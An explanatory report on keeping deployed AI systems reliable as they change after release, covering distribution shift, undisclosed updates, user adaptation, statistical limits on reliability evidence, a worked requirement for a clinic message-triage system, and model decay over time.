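# Keeping AI systems reliable when they change after release, and whether users notice

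## What can change in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people rely on for real work, such as a program that warns nurses which patients may be getting worse, a credit-scoring model, a chatbot, or a coding assistant. Most are built with machine learning, which means developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Before release, they test the model on other examples and record how often it is right. The results apply to one version of the system and one set of data, and both can go out of date.

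The conditions an AI system works in can change even when the system doesn't, as when a new disease arrives or a hospital replaces its records software. The operator, meaning the company or institution that runs the system, can also change the system itself by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. Users can change how they use it, by wording their requests differently or checking fewer of its answers. These changes often happen together, so someone who notices worse results may not know at first what caused them. Different causes need different remedies. For example, undoing a recent update won't help if the results got worse because of a new disease.

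### When the world shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) traces such shifts in medicine to changes in technology, population and behaviour. New records software may deliver the same facts in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of illness to the local hospital. After a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, many people who would otherwise have stayed at home may ask their doctors about it.

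Statisticians classify shifts by which part of a probability distribution moves. Write x for the inputs (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) and y for the outcome to predict (ill or well). P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given an input. The joint distribution factors in two ways: P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, starts from this identity and defines each kind of shift by what changes and what stays put:

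- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The clinic sees older patients, but a patient of a given age and condition is as likely to be ill as before.
- Label shift: P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. An illness becomes more common, but it produces the same symptoms.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. The same patients come in, but the same measurements now point to a different outcome.

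A covariate shift does little harm to a model that is accurate across the whole range of inputs, but few models are. Developers usually have little data on some kinds of case, and the shift can make those cases common.

A medical test can illustrate label shift. Suppose the test has 90% sensitivity, so 90% of ill people test positive, and 90% specificity, so 90% of well people test negative. If 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, 1,000 patients include 100 ill people, of whom 90 test positive, and 900 well people, of whom another 90 test positive. The test's positive predictive value, the proportion of positive results that are correct, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. If the illness then becomes less common and only 2% of patients have it, 1,000 patients include 20 ill people, of whom 18 test positive, and 980 well people, of whom 98 test positive. The positive predictive value falls to 18 out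 of 116, or about 15.5%.

The test itself has not changed. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, and its overall accuracy is 90% in both situations. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice that the chance of a positive result being correct had fallen from one in two to less than one in six.

Anyone who knows the new frequency of the illness can at least reinterpret a positive result without retraining anything. The odds of illness after a positive result are the odds beforehand multiplied by nine (the 90% of ill people who test positive divided by the 10% of well people who do). Odds of 1 to 9 become even, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49.

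Concept shift changes P(y|x), the relation a predictive model estimates, and only fresh cases with known outcomes can show the new relation. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how EuroSCORE, a European formula for the risk of heart surgery, soon went out of date because outcomes improved so fast. Its successor appeared only in 2012, some 13 years after the original. Concept shift can also occur when new knowledge changes the definition of a label, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes. For example, if doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, some patients previously classed as healthy will be classed as ill with the same reading.

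The causes of a real shift are often hard to separate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first local case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts, but having fewer healthy patients cannot by itself raise the total. Newly admitted patients must have set off many of the alerts, or existing patients must have begun to set off more. The researchers counted alerts but did not measure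 their accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts were correct. The University of Michigan had paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

Sometimes only the record-keeping changes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital from the records of more than 40,000 patients at one Boston medical centre. They built a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on every other year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the switch from the ninth edition of the international disease codes, which had 13,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. Predictions got worse around the time of the switch, even though the researchers had merged both sets of codes into broad common chapters to soften the effect. The exact date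 of the change is less certain, because the database disguises admission dates and a case may be placed a year too early or too late.

### What an operator can alter

Operators change their systems to keep up with such shifts, cut costs, add features or fix faults. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, into model, system and surface layers.

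The model layer is the model itself, a very large set of numbers called weights. Further training changes the weights. An operator can also replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run (quantization).

An operator can change much of the system layer around a model without changing the model's weights. This layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the filters that block certain requests or answers, the retrieval component that looks up documents, and the tools the model may call. It also includes routing, which decides which of several models handles a request, and the thinking budget, which limits how much computation goes into an answer. Users cannot see some of these components. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in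 Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the image generator DALL-E 3, whose programming interface by default passed each request to a language model, GPT-4, which rewrote it before any image was made. On the experiment's task, which was to copy a target image, this rewriting eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over its predecessor.

The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model. A chatbot and a programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests, can carry the same model name and behave differently. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* states that updates to the system prompt for its Claude apps do not apply to the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a test from October 2025 in which Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored a piece of ethnonationalist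 pseudo-science. The scores given through the website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2, but two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. The mean score through the API was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no new version, but a post that Musk shared, citing sources inside the company, mentioned an update to the system prompts. A changed prompt is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence is limited to one test prompt and a second-hand remark.

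AI systems other than chatbots can change in just as many ways. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) includes changes to data pipelines, decision thresholds, software dependencies and interfaces, as long as they can alter the outputs or what the outputs mean to a user. For example, the sepsis study counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached a threshold of 6, and a hospital that lowered this threshold would get more alerts from the same model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists the choice of graphics chip, its driver version, compiler settings and misdirected requests among the things that can affect a model's answers.

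Many of these changes happen while the model's name stays the same. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company whose software called deepseek-chat throughout that period would have switched models repeatedly without changing its code.

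### Silent updates, and changes nobody decided on

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users get, without corresponding public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety filter therefore qualifies even if the weights stay the same, while a complete replacement of the model does not if the provider documents it. By this definition the repointing of deepseek-chat was not silent, since DeepSeek recorded it in its release notes, although a user who never read them would have been just as surprised. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) use the term for updates that a provider makes without an explicit change of version. A change that a provider announces but releases under the old name is silent by their definition but not by Abraham and Bucknall's.

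The definition depends heavily on the word "materially," which has no agreed threshold, so silent updates are hard to count. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models to outside programs, over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights. The method tracks shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to its next piece of text, so it can detect changes that no user would notice. The 37 cases show that endpoints change, but not how many of the changes were material.

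A provider can also be unaware of a change. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August, but the company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from ordinary feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. A rule that requires providers to disclose changes cannot cover unintended ones like these until someone discovers them.

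### How operators schedule updates

Medical statisticians have thought longest about when to update a model, because their risk formulas have been in use for decades. Hatherley, building on Jenkins and colleagues, distinguishes three updating regimes.

| Regime | Updates | Monitoring of performance | Collection of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Infrequent, in separate steps, when a problem or an opportunity arises | Occasional, through audits or users' complaints | As needed |
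| Dynamic | Regular, still in separate steps | Continuous | As needed |
| Continuous | Ongoing, with monitoring results and new data feeding back into the model | Continuous | Ongoing |

The names are easy to confuse because Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic" for a model that keeps adjusting as data on new patients arrive, which Hatherley would call "continuous."

EuroSCORE is a conventional case. QRISK, a British formula for heart disease risk, is also conventional by Hatherley's definition, although its developers revise it every year. Yearly revision shortens the delay but does not remove it. If an illness becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years matches the middle of that period, so it is about two and a half years out of date on the day of release.

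Continuous updating closes that gap, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that when a model changes with every new patient, only the next patient is available to test each version. They propose validating the updating process as a whole, but concede that methods for doing so are lacking. A patient whose condition is stable may also get a different risk score from one visit to the next just because the model has changed. A newer version is not necessarily better, either. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data lowered overall accuracy, and other work in which presenting the same data in a different order produced a substantially different model.

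The scheme only partly fits hosted language models because it assumes that an update means learning from new data. A provider can rewrite a system prompt or tighten a filter in an afternoon without any new data.

### One system over time, many copies at once

Hatherley describes two kinds of change in a deployed system. Diachronic evolution is change in one system over time. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. The operator then updates the system. The doctor enters the details of a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. Synchronic variation is a difference between copies of a system at the same moment. Suppose instead that the doctor sees the second patient at another hospital and uses nominally the same system there. The diagnosis is different because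 each hospital has updated its copy on its own patients.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) distinguishes changes in a system over time from differences between copies of it. Hatherley and Sparrow drew this distinction because they thought earlier discussions of adaptive systems had overlooked it and had underestimated how much differences between copies matter. Adaptive systems keep learning in use, while locked systems have parameters that are fixed before deployment. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so copies that learn locally will come to perform differently, and a regulator would have to monitor every copy as well as every version. A patient who moves between hospitals might face different risks at each, even if both use a product with the same name.

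Operators can prevent the divergence through federated learning, in which all copies learn jointly from every hospital's data without moving the data. But this requires computing equipment and common data formats that many hospitals cannot afford, and a copy tuned to local patients may serve them better than one tuned to everybody. Hatherley and Sparrow treat this as a trade-off and do not recommend uniformity in every case.

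Copies of a hosted language model can also differ because the companies serving them set them up differently, even when no copy has learned from its users. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can refuse a request on one service and answer it on the other. They also found that the host Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, did not.

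### How users change, and what they come to expect

People adjust to a system as they use it. Jahani and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the requests written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they found that the change of model alone accounted for 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing requests that suited the new model.

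So people can adapt to a model that nobody has described to them. The conditions in this study were unusually good for adapting, since participants saw the target image beside every attempt and could earn a cash bonus for the best results. They also didn't have to unlearn habits from an earlier model, because no one switched models partway through.

Users also change how closely they supervise. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on a study by Anthropic, reports that this share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they have not simply stopped paying attention.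 The product was improving over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the change in behaviour came from the users.

Such habits rest on what researchers call a mental model, a user's working idea of when the system can be trusted and when it errs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formalises it as a function that assigns "trust" or "don't trust" to every input. Real mental models are rougher because people build them from limited experience, but even a rough one can help a doctor, for example, decide which recommendations to accept and which to check.

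In their example, a doctor uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. Errors fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients. Suppose the old errors all concerned younger patients, whose predictions she checked herself, and she caught all 50 before they did any damage. If the 20 new errors all concern elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, she will miss all of them.

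The example is invented, and the numbers in its last step are extreme, but Bansal and colleagues found in an online game that a more accurate update could lower the joint score of person and machine. People can rebuild their mental model of the system with feedback, but a doctor must wait weeks to learn whether a patient has come back. Rebuilding it is even harder if she cannot understand why the new version answers differently, a condition Hatherley calls update opacity.

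A user's mental model of a system can become outdated even when the system is not updated. For example, a nurse who uses the test described earlier in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill may correctly learn, over months of use, that about half of the positive results are right. If the share of patients who are ill then falls to 2%, five out of six positives will be false alarms, but she will get no release note because the test has not changed.

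## Writing a reliability requirement for a system that changes

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A reliability requirement sets a minimum for that probability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites one of the strictest, which allows a passenger aircraft fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

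The unit for measuring reliability depends on what the system does. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system matters only when it is needed, so engineers state its probability of failure per demand. For flight controls, a failure rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing. For most AI systems, the natural unit is one use, such as one prediction or one completed task.

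### How adaptation unsettles each term

People can change their minds about what counts as a failure, as doctors do when they lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension. An update can also trade one kind of failure for another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of replacing an alarm system under the seemingly obvious rule that the new one must not increase the risk. If the new alarm misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms, whether it increases the risk depends on how people respond to it, so a requirement that only counts errors can't determine whether the replacement is acceptable.

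A reliability requirement for an AI system needs to state how often different conditions occur, as well as which conditions are allowed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car's conditions as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, which covers both how often rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur and whether the car may drive in them. A car allowed to drive in rain may fail more often in a wet winter than in a dry summer without leaving its permitted conditions. If the requirement omits these frequencies, a covariate or label shift can make the system less reliable while every individual case stays within the stated conditions.

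It also matters which version of the system the number describes. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Under that rule, an AI system's operating record from before any update would not count as evidence for the updated system.

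### How much evidence a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p at each use, independently of its other uses. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If n uses pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

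To show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, its operator therefore needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

A system that people use 5,000 times a week would need six weeks without a failure to show that it meets the requirement. If the operator updates it every week, each version gets only 5,000 uses. Even if none of them fails, the operator can only conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 5,000, a bound six times weaker than the requirement. A week without a failure is also poor evidence that an update did no harm, because a version that failed twice as often as the requirement allows would still have a 37% chance of such a week. These calculations assume that the operator learns immediately whether each output was right. A hospital that predicts readmissions has to wait weeks to find out, and may have updated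 the system several times by then.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates would take only a few million miles. Evidence is therefore hardest to get for rare and serious failures. Testing a requirement of at most one error in 100 uses takes only about 300 uses without an error, less than half a day's worth in the example above.

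Fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Reliability kept improving, but each further gain took proportionally longer because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on the harm that fault can do. Developers have to run the repaired software for a long time, and see no failure caused by the repair, to be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before.

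Operators can shorten the wait by replaying stored cases. A new version of a prediction model can process 30,000 old cases before it goes live, if someone has recorded the right answer to each. But the resulting bound applies to the mix of stored cases, and it may be wrong for today's patients if patients have changed since the hospital collected the cases.

### Whether the old version's record can count

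Discarding the old record after every update seems wasteful. If a system has run for a year without a serious failure and its operator corrects one line of its instructions, that year is surely some evidence about the corrected system. Salako and colleagues call the IEC rule too "Draconian" for this reason. They concede that small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but say this rarely happens.

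These researchers and their colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much weight old evidence should carry. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in, but few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one." The result is the least favourable conclusion that any starting point consistent with those beliefs would produce.

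*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the new system's expected failure probability in the worst case is about 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a system that fails every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. More tests can never bring it below 0.1%, because a new system that is no worse than the old one may still fail just as often.

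The assessor can get below that floor with stronger beliefs about the old system, such as some probability that it has no faults. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a machine-learning model whose developers have already measured an error rate above zero.

Old evidence doesn't always reduce the testing that a new system needs, either. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor can give a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 clean uses support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. The classical formula, which ignores the old system, needs only about 40,000 to support the same rate with 99% confidence. The old evidence reduces testing only if the assessor is nearly certain that the new system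 is no worse. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, 100,000 clean uses support a rate of about 1 in 25,500, for which the classical formula needs about 117,000. If the assessor is completely certain, they support about 1 in 38,000, for which it needs 175,000. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that, even with complete certainty, starting from the old system's distribution and updating it with the new system's results is too optimistic, although it appears cautious.

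Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles can fall to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. This leaves open where that confidence comes from. They also propose a more modest claim, the probability of getting through a limited period, such as the next year, without an accident. A company can start with a few cars and add more as the safe miles accumulate.

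A limited claim suits a system with weekly updates because each version has to last only a week, but it still depends on how long the system has already run without failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior information, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of lasting a further time t. After six weeks without failure, the chance of a seventh is 6/7, or 86%. If an update means the earlier record no longer applies, then after the new version's first week without failure, the chance of a second is only 50%.

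Evidence of reliability can lose much of its value when conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much a self-driving car's record in autumn and winter counts as evidence for spring and summer in the same city, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, and 1,000 old scenarios without a failure replace about 120 new ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

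All these results depend on a well-founded belief that the change did not make things worse. Salako and colleagues give examples of what could support this belief, such as engineers fixing a known defect and changing nothing else, or adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because it can alter the model's answers to any input. In the readmission example from Bansal and colleagues, the new version was better on average but worse for elderly patients, so an assessor could have correctly called it "no worse" overall while missing the decline for the patients who mattered most.

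An operator could instead use its record of past updates to estimate the chance that the next one will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for such estimates. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other information, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A year of 52 harmless weekly updates would give 53/54, or about 98%. But to count those updates as harmless, the operator would have to know that each version was no worse than the last, and a week of use can't show that for rare failures.

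### Equal scores, different behaviour

Test scores alone aren't enough, because models with the same score may have learned different things. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They found that such models can behave very differently when conditions change.

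Suppose 1% of a hospital's test cases involve a rare condition. Model A gets all of these right and 94% of the others. Model B gets all of them wrong and 95% of the others. Both score 94% overall, so the hospital can't use that score to choose between them. If the rare condition spreads until it makes up 20% of cases, model A's accuracy rises to about 95% and model B's falls to 76%.

Retraining can replace a model like A with one like B, even if the developers follow the same procedure. A requirement that each version score at least as well as the last would allow this change. The requirement has to specify the cases that matter and set a separate standard for them.

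The choice of cases can also decide which of two systems looks more reliable. Hatherley points out that a comparison between a doctor and an AI system may come out differently for the whole population, the local community, a protected group or patients with one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. The same is true of two versions of one system. Suppose the old version is right for 90% of patients of any age, while the new one is right for 96% of those under 65 and 84% of those over 65. The new version is more accurate than the old one at a hospital where 80% of patients are under 65 (93.6%), but less accurate at a hospital where 25% are (87%). A supplier that tested the update at the first hospital could truthfully report an improvement, even though the update would make accuracy worse at the second.

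One response is to replace the single failure rate with a separate rate for each kind of situation. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in autonomous systems, does this. But each division leaves fewer cases for estimating each rate. A kind of situation that accounts for 2% of 5,000 weekly uses supplies 100 cases, so a week without failures supports an upper bound no lower than 3% on its failure rate.

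### Measuring more than average accuracy

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system behaves the same way twice. Consistency matters particularly for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which it measures with twelve metrics.

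| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, involve similar actions in a similar order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures |
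| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

They measure outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaging the results. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can score very differently. One that always solves the same four tasks out of five scores 1, while one that solves every task in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

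The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made tools fail with 20% probability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and less than accuracy did. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

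Recent models were better at judging how likely they were to succeed overall, and they broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many still had trouble when the researchers reworded a request. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An operator who moves an agent to a larger model may therefore get higher accuracy but less repeatable behaviour.

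Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

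The metrics have limits as the basis for a requirement. The robustness scores are ratios of accuracy under disturbance to normal accuracy, so an agent that solves 30% of tasks with or without the disturbance gets a perfect score. An operator therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well. Five runs are also too few to estimate reliability on any one task precisely. Even if an agent succeeds all five times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that task is 45%. The researchers tested only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, so an agent in another setting could score quite differently.

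### A worked requirement

As an invented example, a system sorts messages from patients at six clinics and marks the urgent ones so that a nurse can call the same day. The clinics receive 5,000 messages a week, of which about 100 are urgent, and the operator updates the system weekly. Nurses read every message within two days, so they then find any urgent ones the system missed. The operator has stored 3,000 urgent messages and a sample of routine ones from the past 30 weeks.

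| Part of the requirement | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Typed messages in English or Spanish from adult patients of the six clinics, with 1% to 4% of messages urgent. Any other kind of message goes straight to a nurse. |
| Overall level | The system catches at least 99% of urgent messages. A new version may miss at most 20 of the 3,000 in the store. |
| Subgroup floors | It catches at least 97% for patients over 75, for messages in Spanish and at each clinic. A new version may miss at most 3 of the 300 stored for each group. |
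| Behaviours that may not change | It marks as urgent all 500 messages on a fixed list about chest pain, trouble breathing and suicidal thoughts. It marks 4% to 8% of all messages as urgent. It never deletes or answers a message. |
| Budget for new errors | A new version may miss at most 3 stored urgent messages that the previous version caught, and at most 10 that the version in use on 1 January caught. |
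| Triggers for retesting | Any change to the model, its instructions, the alert threshold or the records software; a share of urgent messages outside 1% to 4%; or four missed urgent messages in one week. |

The limits on misses are stricter than the percentages to allow for chance. Twenty misses in 3,000 is 0.67%, with a 95% upper bound just under 1%. Three in 300 is 1%, with an upper bound of about 2.6%. The subgroup floors are lower than the overall level because the operator has fewer cases to test in each subgroup. If a group has fewer than about 100 stored urgent messages, the operator can't show that the system meets the 97% floor even if it misses none of them, and the nurses should read that group's messages without waiting for the system to sort them.

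Testing cannot prove that the system will never delete a message. The operator can guarantee this with less work by not giving the software permission to delete anything. The limit on how many messages the system marks exists because the nurses can make 200 to 400 calls a week, but not 1,000.

The budget for new errors limits negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Without it, one version could miss 20 messages, the next could miss 20 different ones, and both would pass. The requirement also compares each version with the one from 1 January, because a limit on each update alone would still let the errors change gradually. At three new misses a week, all 20 could be replaced by different ones in seven weeks, and nurses who had learned which messages to double-check would be checking the wrong ones. This comparison only works if the operator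 can still run the January version, which may be impossible if an outside provider has withdrawn the snapshot.

The operator should keep some of the stored messages hidden from the developers, who may otherwise fit a version to those particular messages by adjusting it until it passes. The operator should also replace the oldest messages with recent ones, since patients and their ways of describing symptoms change.

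The clinics rely on the nurses' reading to limit the harm when the system misses an urgent message. The requirement does not set a limit as low as one miss in 10,000 urgent messages, and the operator could not show that the system met such a limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in the British nuclear industry, where guidelines rule out assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants have separate safeguards. The clinics' arrangement works only if the nurses keep reading carefully. Two days may be too long for some patients, so the fixed list covers the most dangerous symptoms.

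The triggers for retesting cover changes in the world as well as changes to the software. Whether a change also needs a regulator's approval is a separate legal question. A system that misses exactly 1% of urgent messages will miss one a week on average, but by chance it will miss four or more in about one week a year. A trigger of four misses in a week would therefore cause about one unnecessary retest a year, which the operator can accept. A trigger of two misses would cause an unnecessary retest about one week in four.

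## Deciding how far a system may adapt after release

The message-sorting system in the worked requirement changed only when its operator issued an update. Operators can allow less change than that, or much more. The strictest choice is a locked model, which stays as it was at release. An operator who wants fresher predictions can retrain the model on a schedule and test each version before it goes live, or retrain it on users' reactions within hours. Some systems go further and store what happens during each task for later use, while the model's weights stay fixed. Their behaviour can change after any task, with no new version to test.

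### Locked models

A locked model is the easiest to reason about. Its test results still apply to the version in use, each use without a failure adds to the evidence of its reliability, and its users have time to learn where it errs. But the conditions it was fitted to change over time.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how four standard kinds of model age on 32 datasets from hospital operations, air travel, finance and weather. They simulated 20,000 deployments at random dates, each time training a model on one year of data, measuring its error, and measuring it again on data from a random number of days later. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. Some models got worse slowly, others stayed accurate for a year and then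 failed suddenly, and in a third group the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. On one dataset a neural network broke down after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout, so an operator can't tell from the data alone how long a model will be safe to use.

The usual accuracy figures can hide this decay. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed six years of records from 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission on arrival, and the sum of these probabilities forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. They measured the model's performance by AUROC and daily bed error. AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen admitted child a higher probability than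 a randomly chosen child who went home, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Daily bed error is the gap between forecast and actual admissions.

Without retraining, the AUROC fell only from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but the error in daily bed forecasts rose from 2.73 to 10.6 at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. The later forecasts were mostly too low.

An invented example shows how one measure can worsen while the other barely changes. A model gives 100 children a 10% chance of admission and 50 children a 40% chance, so it forecasts 10 + 20 = 30 admissions. Some years later the true rates are 15% and 50%, and the hospital admits 15 + 25 = 40 children, ten more than forecast. The model has lost its calibration, meaning that its probabilities no longer match the actual admission rates. But the second group is still the riskier one, so the model ranks patients nearly as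 well as before, and its AUROC falls only from 0.71 to 0.70.

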